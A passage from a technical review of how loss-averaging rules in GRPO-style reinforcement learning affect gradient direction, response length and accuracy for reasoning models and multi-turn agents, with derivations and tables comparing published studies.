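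Huang and colleagues take the upward drift of their per-token loss as a sign that long failures were skewing the gradient. But the size of that loss depends on the choice of baseline. For rewards of 0 and 1, let $b$ be the baseline, $s$ the standard deviation, and $p$ the fraction of the group's tokens that belong to successes. Before the first update, the per-token loss is

$$-\frac{\sum_i T_iA_i}{\sum_i T_i}=\frac{b-p}{s}$$

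In the example, $b$ is 0.5, $p$ is 15,000/32,000 or 0.469, and $s$ is 0.5, which gives 0.0625. Subtracting $p$ from each reward instead of $b$ would make the loss exactly zero. A fixed baseline doesn't change the expected gradient when tokens count equally, so a drifting loss isn't evidence that the gradient's direction is wrong.

The flat loss curves under per-trajectory and balanced averaging don't show that training is going well, because both rules make the loss before the first update zero by construction, even for a model that is getting worse. The fall in accuracy late in training is much better evidence against per-token averaging than the loss curve is.

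*Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (HAPO; Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes the baseline in this way. It copies each trajectory's reward to all of its tokens and computes the mean and standard deviation over the group's pooled tokens. Long trajectories therefore count for more in the mean, and the token advantages sum to zero. In the example, success tokens get an advantage of +1.06 and failure tokens get −0.94.

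For rewards of 0 and 1, this update differs from Balanced Aggregation only by a common factor within each group. Subtracting $p$ leaves each success token with $1-p=N_-/(N_++N_-)$ and each failure token with $-N_+/(N_++N_-)$. Dividing both by $N_+N_-/(N_++N_-)$ gives $1/N_+$ and $-1/N_-$, the proportions Balanced Aggregation uses. HAPO also changes the sampling temperature, the clipping limits and the advantages of individual tokens, so its 3-point gain over DAPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B can't be credited to the new mean alone.

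The same baseline can also be derived by minimizing gradient variance. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) shows that the variance is lowest when the baseline is an average reward that weights each attempt by the squared size of its summed score. If this squared size grows in proportion to length, which is close to He and colleagues' assumption, the best baseline is the length-weighted mean reward. According to Schwab, the coding company Cognition uses a length-weighted baseline to reduce variance in SWE-2, introduced in September 2026.

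Improving the baseline reduces noise only modestly. If squared gradient size is proportional to length, the noise under equal token weights is proportional to $p(1-p)+(b-p)^2$. For the bug-fixing example, moving the baseline from 0.5 to 0.469 reduces it by only 0.4%. If half the attempts succeed and failures are on average twice as long as successes, the plain mean gives 12.5% more variance than the best baseline. By the same kind of calculation, the spread of lengths in the bug-fixing example adds 64% to the variance. If sign-length coupling does serious harm, it probably does so more through clipping and repeated updates than through the first update.

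Balanced Aggregation has a stronger theoretical case than VL Norm on direction. Schwab showed that weighting preserves the direction if all successes share one weight and all failures share another. In large groups, Balanced Aggregation nearly meets this condition, because $N_+$ and $N_-$ barely depend on any single trajectory. VL Norm with a positive $\alpha$ doesn't meet it, because it gives successes of different lengths different weights.

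### A learned preference over length

Wang and colleagues would rather not fix the weights at all. In λ-GRPO, training adjusts the factor $f$ on each trajectory's per-token weight, which depends on how the trajectory's length compares with the rest of the group:

$$h_i=1+r\,\frac{T_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad f_i=G\,\frac{\exp(h_i^{\lambda})}{\sum_{j=1}^{G}\exp(h_j^{\lambda})}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the trajectory lengths in the group. The parameter $r$ sets how strongly length matters and was 1/9 in the experiments. A positive $\lambda$ favours long trajectories and a negative one favours short ones. Training starts at $\lambda=0$, where every factor is 1 and the rule is per-token averaging.

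The next table compares the mixtures' trajectory shares in the bug-fixing example. The value $\lambda = -1$ is only an illustration.

| Attempt | Per-trajectory; VL Norm, $\alpha=1$ | VL Norm, $\alpha=0.75$ | λ-GRPO, $\lambda=-1$ | Balanced | Per-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short success | 25% | 20.5% | 11.2% | 10.0% | 9.4% |
| Long success | 25% | 29.0% | 36.5% | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| Short failure | 25% | 20.5% | 11.2% | 8.8% | 9.4% |
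| Long failure | 25% | 30.1% | 41.1% | 41.2% | 43.8% |

Even at $\lambda=-1$, λ-GRPO stays close to per-token averaging. A token in the short success counts 1.23 times as much as one in the long success, compared with four times under per-trajectory averaging. Matching that fourfold ratio would require $\lambda$ of about −6.

Training $\lambda$ on the same objective as the model is questionable. On the first update after sampling, a trajectory contributes $T_iA_i$ to that objective before weighting, so $\lambda$ can raise the objective by shifting weight from failures to successes, without the model solving any more problems. In the example, the successes contribute 3,000 and 12,000, and the failures contribute −3,000 and −14,000. The longest attempt failed, so the gradient for $\lambda$ is about −0.023 and, with a learning rate of 0.1, one update changes $\lambda$ by −0.0023. After a few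 hundred similar updates, the long success would also have noticeably less weight, although nothing was wrong with it. $\lambda$ adjusts to whether long attempts tend to succeed, but a developer could want to reinforce long successes more strongly because they are rare.

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on 8,523 mathematics problems with a limit of 2,048 tokens. These are average scores on eight benchmarks, as percentages:

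| Model size | Per-trajectory | Per-token | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.9 | 36.5 | **37.8** |
| 3B | 42.8 | 42.6 | **43.8** |
| 7B | 51.8 | 51.9 | **53.5** |

λ-GRPO has the best average at every size, though not on every benchmark. The 7B model did worse with it than with either simple rule on MATH500, for instance. The two simple rules differ by at most 0.6 points, even though their weights are far apart, so it is surprising that a small departure from one of them should add 1.2 to 1.6 points. Wang and colleagues report no spread between repeated runs, and they plot accuracy, entropy and answer length but not $\lambda$. It is therefore unclear which way the preference moved, or whether it moved far enough to matter.

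A developer who wants to favor shorter or longer answers can do so in the reward, where the size of the preference is explicit. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) did this in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, using a length penalty that is stronger on easy problems. With per-token averaging and no penalty, their Qwen3-4B-Base model scored 19.5% on AIME 2024 and used over 12,000 tokens per answer. With the same averaging rule, the best of several penalty settings scored 24.7% and used about 6,600 tokens.

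## Effects on response length and accuracy in reasoning tasks

The averaging rule can change how long a model's answers become even when the reward ignores length, but researchers disagree about the direction. In the Dr. GRPO experiments, dividing by a constant instead of by each answer's length limited how much answers grew. When Liu, Yin and colleagues cancelled the same division in GSPO, answers grew faster, though both teams say they removed a length bias.

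Other sources also disagree about how averaging affects response length. Yongsheng Lian's *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* reports that GRPO's per-trajectory averaging favours shorter answers. *R²PO* (2026) describes a "verbosity bias" in standard GRPO that makes wrong answers longer. Verma's guide *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) attributes long answers to per-token averaging and recommends per-trajectory averaging to fix them.

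Some sources confuse the two averaging rules. Verma's chapter on averaging, which has no measurements, argues that per-token averaging spreads the penalty for a long wrong answer thinly over many tokens. Per-trajectory averaging does this, because it gives every answer a fixed share to spread over its tokens. *Debate as Reward* (2026) makes the opposite mistake. It faults standard GRPO for giving long outputs disproportionately large gradients and credits Dr. GRPO with making every response contribute equally, which is what the original GRPO rule does.

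The label "GRPO" does not reliably identify how the loss is normalized. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) lists per-token averaging for its standard GRPO runs and calls the constant divisor "sequence mean". Since verl and Hugging Face's library also average per token by default, a length curve labelled "GRPO" is hard to interpret unless the paper gives the loss setting.

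### Measured lengths under the two averages

Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the Countdown number puzzle and found that DAPO consistently produced longer answers than GRPO. The model and data were the same, but DAPO also had a looser upper clipping limit and no penalty for drifting from a reference model. That penalty probably isn't what kept GRPO's answers short, because they got shorter when Lian weakened it. With a weak penalty, GRPO produced minimal answers, some without any reasoning, that still earned a reward.

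A token-level loss may lengthen answers because it removes the large weights that per-trajectory averaging puts on the tokens of short correct answers. This seems more likely than Lian's suggestion that the loss gives feedback at every step, so the model extends its answer to collect more reward. Both rules give every token in an answer the same advantage, and neither rewards individual steps.

Nohara and colleagues compared the two averages more cleanly and found a different problem with per-trajectory averaging. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it left wrong answers much longer than correct ones, and training became unstable. The same thing happened with DRPO, which also divides by each answer's length. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training was stable with both averages.

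They attribute the difference to how much lengths vary among answers to the same prompt. At the start of training, the coefficient of variation was 1.10 for the base model and 0.45 for the distilled one. Dividing by lengths as uneven as the base model's gives very uneven token weights. The instability counts against using the effective number of trajectories to choose a rule. With 16 answers per prompt and a coefficient of variation of 1.10, the effective number is about 7 under per-token averaging and 16 under per-trajectory averaging, yet the per-trajectory runs were the unstable ones.

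The measurement in *R²PO* is much weaker evidence. After 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers to 100 grade-school problems had grown from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while correct ones stayed at 212. Critics of length division predict this pattern, but the growth is only 5%, and the paper includes no run with another averaging rule for comparison.

### The net push on length

These findings can be compatible because neither averaging method always makes answers longer or shorter. The direction of the effect depends on which attempts in a group succeed.

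Suppose that an update could change the probability of each sampled attempt independently. Let $f_i$ be an attempt's advantage times its token weight. Attempts with an above-average $f_i$ become more likely and the rest become less likely, so the average length changes in proportion to $\text{Cov}(T,f)$. To compare the rules, set the token weight to 1 under per-token averaging and to $\bar T/T_i$ under per-trajectory averaging. Because the advantages sum to zero, the pushes are

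$$\text{per token: }\ \frac{1}{G}\sum_i T_iA_i\qquad\qquad \text{per trajectory: }\ -\frac{\bar T^2}{G}\sum_i\frac{A_i}{T_i}$$

Dividing by a constant rescales the per-token push. Long attempts dominate the per-token sum, while short attempts dominate the per-trajectory sum. The table applies both formulas to groups of four with a mean length of 6,000 tokens and advantages of +1 and −1. A value of −3,000 means a step of size 0.01 would shorten the average answer by about 30 tokens.

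| Group | Successes (tokens) | Failures (tokens) | Push, per-trajectory | Push, per-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures longer | 2,000 and 4,000 | 6,000 and 12,000 | −4,500 | −3,000 |
| One runaway failure, one quick failure | 5,000 and 5,000 | 2,000 and 12,000 | +1,650 | −1,000 |
| All successes longer | 6,000 and 12,000 | 2,000 and 4,000 | +4,500 | +3,000 |
| One long success, one quick success | 2,000 and 12,000 | 5,000 and 5,000 | −1,650 | +1,000 |

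Token averaging and per-trajectory averaging both shorten answers when every failure is longer than every success, and both lengthen them when every success is longer than every failure. The exact lengths determine which rule has the larger effect. The two rules change length in opposite directions only when the failures, or the successes, include both very short and very long attempts. If the failures do, per-trajectory averaging mostly penalizes the short one, so answers get longer. If the successes do, it mostly rewards the short one, so answers get shorter.

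Lian's successes without reasoning look like the last row of the table. Nohara and colleagues' base model, with its widely varying response lengths and long failures, looks more like the second row. So do the long gibberish answers that Yu and colleagues saw while developing DAPO. These matches are plausible but unconfirmed, since none of these researchers report the two sums. Logging the sums would take a few lines of code and test the explanation directly.

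The formulas also imply that if successes and failures have the same distribution of lengths, dividing by length neither shortens nor lengthens answers on average, whatever the success rate. Subtracting the group mean gives the rarer outcome a larger advantage, which exactly offsets its rarity. Liu, Yin and colleagues make the common argument that dividing by length shortens answers when accuracy is high and lengthens them when it is low, but this does not hold when the length distributions are the same.

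Accuracy can matter if something upsets this balance. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) discusses the extreme case, where dividing by length favours short answers if training uses only correct ones, and long answers if it uses only wrong ones. GSPO is closer than GRPO to training only on correct answers, because its clipping removes more failures than successes. This could explain why removing the length division had opposite effects in GSPO and in the Dr. GRPO experiments. In GSPO, it removed a preference for short successes, whereas in the Dr. GRPO experiments it may mainly have restored the penalty on long failures.

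*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) switches to a constant divisor, but this should help less than the paper's argument implies. The model lists objects in crowded images, so a longer output usually means more objects. Early in training, short outputs were more likely to have positive advantages, and the paper adopts the constant divisor to stop the model from listing too few objects. The constant removes the extra weight on short outputs. But if short outputs really do score better, training with a constant divisor still pushes the model towards them, as in the first row of the table.

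### Truncation, length penalties and repeated updates

A token limit creates long failures, because an answer that the limit cuts off usually counts as wrong. Per-token averaging is much more sensitive to these failures than per-trajectory averaging. If the runaway failure in the second row grew from 12,000 to 24,000 tokens, the per-token push would change from −1,000 to −4,000, while the per-trajectory push would stay positive and rise to about +2,870.

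Leaving cut-off answers out of the loss removes this check on length. Without the 12,000-token failure, the per-token push in the same group would change from −1,000 to +500. Nohara and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tried to reproduce GFPO, a method for shortening answers. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and trained only on the 8 shortest, but the model's answers grew longer than with ordinary DAPO. They suspect this happened because the model no longer learned from long wrong answers.

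The effect of ignoring cut-off answers also depends on the length limit. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested this filter on two Qwen3-8B models. It made answers longer when the limit was about 20,000 tokens, as the simple calculation suggests, but shorter when the limit was about 8,000, which the calculation doesn't explain. At the higher limit, the cut-off answers were mostly repetitive or failed to stop, while at the lower one many contained sound but unfinished reasoning.

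Length penalties can overwhelm the averaging rule, sometimes by accident. Suppose that a correct answer earns $1-\gamma T_i$ and a wrong one earns 0. In a group where every answer is correct, the rewards differ only by length, and dividing by their standard deviation gives

$$A_i=-\frac{T_i-\bar T}{\text{std}(T)}$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ cancels out, so a tiny penalty has the same effect as a large one. *APR* (2026) points out this loss of control over the penalty's strength and avoids it by using DAPO, which excludes groups where this happens.

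*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) shows a different problem in groups with both correct and incorrect answers. Subtracting the group mean compares a correct answer's length with the average correct length multiplied by the pass rate. If half the answers are correct and the correct ones average 6,000 tokens, the comparison point is 3,000. A correct answer of 4,000 tokens then loses some of its advantage for being too long, even though it is shorter than the average correct answer.

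The number of updates per batch can reverse the trend in answer length. Nohara and colleagues first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with DAPO's default of 16 updates per round of sampling, and answers got shorter while test scores fell. With one update per round, answers kept getting longer and scores stayed stable. The gap between the probabilities computed by their sampling and training software also grew much larger with 16 updates, so they think this mismatch contributed.

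The formulas alone can be misleading, as Hu and colleagues' tool-using model shows. Under per-token averaging, its attempts grew longer even though many hit the limit, which should have pushed length down strongly. The formulas don't account for the outdated samples or the comparison across prompts in that training.

### Accuracy in independent comparisons

A change in response length isn't enough to tell whether accuracy improved. Nohara and colleagues trained models with length penalties of different strengths and usually found the best accuracy at an intermediate length, but the best length depended on the test. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the longest answers were less accurate than medium-length ones on AIME 2024, while on the harder AIME 2025 accuracy rose almost steadily with length, from 13.3% to 21.5%. A rule that lengthens answers could therefore look harmful on one test and helpful on the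 other.

As responses got longer, the model's most frequent answer to a problem was correct more often, but individual attempts differed from it more often. Accuracy per attempt fell when the second effect outweighed the first. Raising the test limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens didn't change this pattern, so truncation during testing wasn't the cause.

*Tricks or Traps?* has the most direct comparison of per-token and per-trajectory averaging. Liu, Liu and colleagues kept the rest of the training method the same, with eight answers per prompt and a limit of 8,192 tokens, and tested on six mathematics benchmarks. They compared Qwen3-8B-Base, which was only pretrained, with Qwen3-8B, which had also been trained to follow instructions and reason. The base model learned faster and reached a higher peak accuracy with per-token averaging, especially on hard problems. Per-trajectory averaging worked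 better for Qwen3-8B in most settings.

Liu, Liu and colleagues think that a model with stable reasoning doesn't need equal token weights. A more specific explanation may be that response lengths vary more in some models than in others, based on Nohara and colleagues' measurements of a base model and a distilled one. Huang and colleagues also favour per-token averaging when lengths vary a lot. The noise formula from He and colleagues predicts the opposite, so these results suggest that noise from unequal lengths isn't the main factor on base models. The advantage of per-trajectory averaging on the non-base model is less certain, because reinforcement learning improved that model's accuracy by only about 2% in total.

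Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran a far larger study, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in all. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with 16 answers per prompt and room for about 14,000 tokens per answer. To compare methods, they fitted this curve to accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems:

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

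Here $R_C$ is the accuracy after $C$ GPU-hours, $R_0$ is the starting accuracy, and $A$ is the ceiling (not the advantage). $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" compared per-trajectory averaging, per-token averaging within each prompt's group, and per-token averaging over the whole batch. Averaging within the group had the highest fitted accuracy ceiling, so it became part of the final recipe, ScaleRL. Retraining ScaleRL with per-trajectory averaging for 16,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling within 0.02 of the original, which is the margin of error estimated from three repeated runs.

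The longer comparison deserves more trust because the early tests relied much more on extrapolation to rank performance ceilings. Most of those tests lasted about 4,000 GPU-hours. On ScaleRL's fitted curve ($A=0.61$, $C_{\text{mid}}=2{,}542$, $B=1.92$), a run has made about 70% of its eventual gain by then and about 97% by 16,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues conclude that the averaging rule mainly affects how efficiently a model learns, not how good it eventually becomes.

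That conclusion may depend on ScaleRL's length control, which interrupts long reasoning after 10,000 to 12,000 tokens and makes the model give an answer. This prevents the extreme lengths at which the rules differ most. Fewer than 5% of answers hit the limit for most of training. In less controlled runs, training typically broke down once 10% to 15% of answers hit the limit, and a rule that changes length could matter more there. The study also didn't test a constant divisor.

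Liu, Yin and colleagues in effect tested equal token weighting by multiplying GSPO's loss by response length. They report gains over GSPO on AIME 2024 of up to 2.9% with a 7-billion-parameter base model and 6.9% with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the larger gain amounts to about two problems. On a visual mathematics test, their method beat GSPO by at most 0.5%.

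Lian's accuracy results are harder to interpret because DAPO and GRPO differed in several ways. DAPO without its prompt filter beat GRPO by 2.5 points on grade-school mathematics, 1.8 on a general knowledge test and 0.7 on competition mathematics. The two tied on a set of reasoning puzzles. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) found a slight advantage for per-token averaging, with fewer spikes in the loss, but its models don't generate text in the usual left-to-right order.

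Detecting differences of one or two points takes many repeated runs. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) studied a different question, whether splitting the same text into different tokens affects training, but its results show how much runs can vary. Across 18 pairs of runs on grade-school mathematics, the average difference was 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. That implies a standard deviation of about 5 points for the difference within a single pair. Other setups may be less noisy, since those runs trained on a fixed set of answers and a few ended with very low accuracy. Even so, one run per rule can't establish a one-point difference like the one in DAPO's ablation. Other settings can also change which rule performs best, as the learning rate did for a 4-billion-parameter model on a multi-turn task in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long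 Horizon Interaction* (2026).

### Averaging rules in published recipes

Published recipes use all three rules, but few test the choice. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which trains a medical reasoning model, adopts DAPO's per-token average to avoid penalizing long answers too little. It divides only by the number of tokens in each local batch, so its weights move towards per-trajectory averaging if those batches are very small. *Falcon Perception-HD* justifies its constant divisor with a derivation. *Debate as Reward* names Dr. GRPO as the method for its 14-billion-parameter model, but describes that method as normalizing by length. If the code also normalizes by length, the model was trained with a rule closer to that of the original GRPO. The Qwen3 models were trained with GSPO. Both GSPO and the GRPO baseline in its published tests weight trajectories equally.

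DAPO and ScaleRL both use per-token averaging within each group, and they are the main reports that compare it with per-trajectory averaging. In both, the choice has little effect on final accuracy. Khatri and colleagues remark that the reports on Magistral, Kimi k1.5 and MiniMax's models describe their training recipes in detail but lack extensive experiments showing that their choices beat the alternatives. A rule's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it works better.

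## Effects in agent episodes with many turns

In an agent episode, the model's turns alternate with the environment's replies until the agent finishes the task or reaches a turn limit. Training code masks the environment's replies out of the loss and gives every model turn the same advantage, as *Drowning in Routine* (2026) describes.

Agents often fail by running out of turns, which makes failures much longer than successes. In *AsyncWebRL*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use real websites, and at the start of training failures averaged 12.5 steps and successes 5.1. In tasks like this, late turns come mostly from failures. If only failing episodes reach turn 40, every token written there has a negative advantage. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) splits the positive and negative weight in an update by turn, and scales each turn's part by the probability that an episode gets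 that far.

### One training row per turn

A 50-turn episode can be too long to process as a single text. Many systems therefore store each turn as a separate training row containing a short window of recent history and the model's response.

*Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. The same model attempted one task twice. In the successful attempt, the model wrote 1,663 tokens over 14 turns. In the failed attempt, it wrote 6,446 tokens before reaching the 50-turn limit. With equal token weights, the failed attempt gets 79.5% of the loss weight.

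The "seq-mean-token-mean" setting may make little difference here. If each row holds one turn, the code averages over the tokens in each turn and then over all turns, so the failed trajectory's 50 of the 64 rows still get 78.1% of the weight. In the table below, $S_i$ is the number of turns in trajectory $i$, $M$ is the total number of turns in the group, and $\ell_{i,h}$ is the number of tokens in turn $h$ of trajectory $i$. The weights in the third row must all be multiplied by the same constant to add up to 1.

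| Averaging rule | Weight on a token in turn $h$ | Share of the 14-turn success | Share of the 50-turn failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | $1/\sum_j T_j$ | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| Within each turn, then over all turns | $1/(M\,\ell_{i,h})$ | 21.9% | 78.1% |
| Sum over each trajectory's tokens, divided by its number of turns | $1/(G\,S_i)$ | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| Per trajectory | $1/(G\,T_i)$ | 50% | 50% |

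Bai and colleagues describe the third rule as standard for multi-step GRPO. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), on an agent that operates a phone, likewise divides by each trajectory's own number of steps.

Averaging within turns also changes the weights inside a trajectory. Every turn gets the same total weight, so each token in a long turn gets less. If an agent writes a 500-token plan in one turn and a 20-token command in the next, each token of the command gets 25 times the weight of each token of the plan. The other rules in the table weight all tokens in a trajectory equally.

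### Turn averaging in ARLArena

In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared per-token averaging with "seq-mean-token-mean" on four agent tasks. Their code splits each trajectory into single-turn samples, and their formula averages over turns. The experiment therefore compares weighting tokens equally with weighting turns equally, and neither method weights trajectories equally.

Besides ALFWorld, the tasks were WebShop, where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description; Sokoban, a puzzle where the agent pushes boxes onto targets; and competition mathematics with Python as a tool. The table gives success rates as percentages. For mathematics, a problem counts as solved if at least one of four answers is correct.

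| Task | Model size | Turn limit | Token limit per turn | Per-token | Within each turn first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 4B | 50 | 512 | 62.4 | **72.6** |
| WebShop | 4B | 15 | 512 | **57.7** | 51.3 |
| Sokoban | 4B | 15 | 512 | **83.9** | 68.7 |
| Mathematics, AIME | 4B | 5 | 4,096 | **50.0** | 27.6 |
| Mathematics, AIME 2025 | 4B | 5 | 4,096 | **30.8** | 21.6 |
| ALFWorld | 8B | 50 | 512 | **50.9** | 49.3 |
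| WebShop | 8B | 15 | 512 | 74.0 | **83.6** |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the aggregation rule has limited effect, but "inconsistent" would describe their results better. Some differences exceed 10 points, and the effects on ALFWorld and WebShop both change sign between the 4B and 8B models. Each result is a single figure with no reported spread, so part of this is probably variation between runs.

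The largest loss is in mathematics, which they attribute to the wide range of response lengths there. Turn averaging may be a more specific reason. A turn in the mathematics task can be eight times as long as in the other tasks, so averaging within turns can dilute a long stretch of reasoning much more there. The gain on ALFWorld with the 4B model is harder to explain. If successful and failed trajectories have about the same number of tokens per turn, as in Zhang and colleagues' example, turn averaging hardly changes the trajectory shares, so equal weight for trajectories can't explain the gain.

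### Counting an outcome once per turn

Storing turns as rows can change the advantages as well as the loss weights. Some code copies a trajectory's reward to each of its rows and then computes the group's mean over rows, so a 50-turn failure counts as 50 failures. The mean becomes

$$\mu_{\text{row}}=\frac{\sum_i S_i r_i}{\sum_i S_i},\qquad \mu_{\text{row}}-\bar r=\frac{\text{Cov}(S,r)}{\bar S}$$

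where $\bar r$ is the ordinary mean reward and $\bar S$ is the mean number of turns. In the ALFWorld pair, the mean falls from 0.5 to 14/64, or 0.22. The standard deviation changes too, and the advantages become +1.89 for the success and −0.53 for the failure, instead of +1 and −1.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) derives the general effect for rewards of 0 and 1. If failures take $\Delta$ times as many turns as successes on average, counting each outcome once per turn instead of once per trajectory multiplies positive advantages by $\sqrt{\Delta}$ and divides negative ones by $\sqrt{\Delta}$. Both practices are common. According to the same paper, the released code for Agent Lightning and for the GRPO baseline of GiGPO, another agent-training method, counts once per turn. ToRL, SimpleTIR, Search-R1 and AgentGym-RL count once per trajectory. All six average the loss per token.

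Counting by row happens to offset much of the sign-length coupling that equal token weights create, even though it looks like a mistake. Row-counted advantages satisfy $\sum_i S_iA_i=0$. If turns have similar numbers of tokens, $T_i$ is roughly proportional to $S_i$, so $\sum_i T_iA_i$ is also close to zero. The long failure has more tokens, but each gets a smaller penalty. HAPO's length-weighted mean does almost the same with tokens in place of turns, so a system that counts outcomes by row and averages per token is close to Balanced Aggregation within each group.

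### Outcome-Mass Alignment on household tasks

Zhang and colleagues propose adding two corrections to the method they start from. *Outcome Alignment* counts each trajectory once when computing the group's mean and standard deviation. *Mass Alignment* switches the loss to per-trajectory averaging.

Outcome Alignment alone is ordinary GRPO with per-token averaging, and the two corrections together give the original GRPO rule applied to whole trajectories. The next table shows the weights for the ALFWorld pair. Positive weight is the successful trajectory's share times its advantage, and negative weight is the absolute value of the same product for the failed one.

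| Setup | Advantages | Positive weight | Negative weight | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither correction | +1.89, −0.53 | 0.39 | 0.42 | −0.03 |
| Outcome Alignment only | +1, −1 | 0.21 | 0.79 | −0.59 |
| Mass Alignment only | +1.89, −0.53 | 0.94 | 0.26 | +0.68 |
| Both | +1, −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The uncorrected code is nearly balanced, and applying either correction alone upsets that balance. Zhang and colleagues' training logs fit this arithmetic. Near the start of an update, the loss roughly equals the negative of the net weight. The average loss was positive with Outcome Alignment alone, negative with Mass Alignment alone, close to zero with both, and slightly positive with neither.

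Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters for 150 updates, each using eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. The main runs used one random seed, and they later repeated the experiment on the larger model with two more seeds. The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld validation tasks that the model completed after the last update.

| Setup | 3B, main run | 3B, mean of two further runs | 1.5B, main run |
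|---|---|---|---|
| Neither correction | 74.2 | 70.3 | 73.4 |
| Outcome Alignment only | 61.7 | 66.8 | 38.3 |
| Mass Alignment only | 77.3 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Both | **81.2** | **86.3** | **82.8** |

Correcting only the group mean made the agents worse, most likely because the long failures then counted at their full weight. The comparison between Outcome Alignment alone and both corrections is the most relevant to choosing an averaging rule, because both setups count each outcome once and differ only in how they average the loss. Per-trajectory averaging scored higher by 19.5 points at 3B and 44.5 at 1.5B in the main runs, and by 23.4 and 15.6 points in the two further runs. These results strongly support Fan and colleagues' worry about agents that keep searching until they run out of budget.

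The advantage over the uncorrected code is smaller, at 7.0 points for the 3B model and 9.4 for the 1.5B model. The validation set has 128 tasks, so 7 points is nine tasks. The gain is more credible because using both corrections also beat the uncorrected code in the two further runs, by 16 points on average.

Mass Alignment alone had the highest success rate at both model sizes when averaged over the whole of the main runs rather than measured at the end. At 3B, it averaged 60.1%, against 58.2% with both corrections. It also shortened episodes and lowered entropy earliest. Its surplus of positive weight probably helps at first, when successes are rare and the model has most to gain from repeating them.

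Zhang and colleagues also added both corrections to two other methods on the 3B model. Success rose from 65.6% to 70.3% with GSPO and from 88.3% to 89.8% with GiGPO. GiGPO compares whole episodes and also actions taken in the same state. It already gives different turns different advantages, which may leave less for the averaging rule to fix.

The trajectory shares are exactly equal only if the code processes a whole group at once. In the ALFWorld runs, each GPU processed rows in pieces of 32, so a 50-turn failure never fit in one piece. The code gives each row its fraction of the trajectory's weight, then divides by the sum of the fractions in the piece. If one piece held only rows from 50-turn failures and another only rows from 14-turn successes, this division would cancel the correction, and tokens in both pieces would have nearly equal weight again. Mixing rows from different trajectories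 makes this less likely.

### Mixed results in WebShop

Failures in WebShop are not consistently longer than successes, and the two corrections had no consistent effect there. On the 1.5B model, the success rate was 65.6% with neither correction, 58.6% with Outcome Alignment, 52.3% with Mass Alignment and 70.3% with both. On the 3B model, using both lowered the success rate from 64.8% to 57.0%.

In two further 1.5B runs, the setup with both corrections scored higher than the uncorrected one, at 58.2% against 47.3%, although its average over training was slightly lower. These results are noisy. The uncorrected setup scored 65.6% in the main run and about 47% in each of the others, a gap as large as the largest difference in the main experiment. Validation used slightly less random sampling in the later runs, but this seems unlikely to explain 18 points.

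Zhang and colleagues then made success count for more in a modified task called WebShop-SOL. A successful purchase earns about 10 points, while a failed one earns at most 1 and no longer ends the episode. Both corrections together raised the 3B model's success rate from 64.8% to 73.4%, in a single run. The new ending rule may matter as much as the new reward. An agent that buys the wrong product now continues until it succeeds or reaches the limit, so failed episodes are long again, as in ALFWorld. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing WebShop-SOL with ordinary WebShop doesn't isolate the cause of the difference.

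### What the corrections do to the gradient

To isolate the effect of the weights, Zhang and colleagues took saved groups of eight attempts and computed the gradient of each attempt's average token log-probability. They then combined each group's same eight gradients using the weights from each setup, without updating the model. In the table, a norm of 1 means that the combined gradient is as long as it is with neither correction. A cosine of 1 means that two gradients point in the same direction, and a negative cosine means that they partly oppose each other.

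| Task | Failure length ÷ success length | Norm, Outcome only | Norm, Mass only | Norm, both | Cosine, Outcome only and Mass only | Cosine, neither and both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| ALFWorld | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 0.94 | 0.261 | 0.998 |
| ALFWorld | 2.17 | 1.93 | 2.72 | 1.30 | −0.421 | 0.947 |
| ALFWorld | 3.59 | 2.41 | 3.46 | 1.31 | −0.506 | 0.985 |
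| ALFWorld | 8.78 | 2.44 | 5.05 | 1.60 | −0.368 | 0.982 |

When successes and failures are equally long, the choice of weights makes little difference. As failures get longer, the gradients from using Outcome Alignment alone and Mass Alignment alone grow and begin to oppose each other. This is probably because attempts at the same task share much of their wording and format. When positive and negative weights balance, their effects on this shared text mostly cancel. Outcome Alignment alone leaves excess negative weight, which makes the shared text less likely, while Mass Alignment alone leaves excess positive weight, which makes it more likely.

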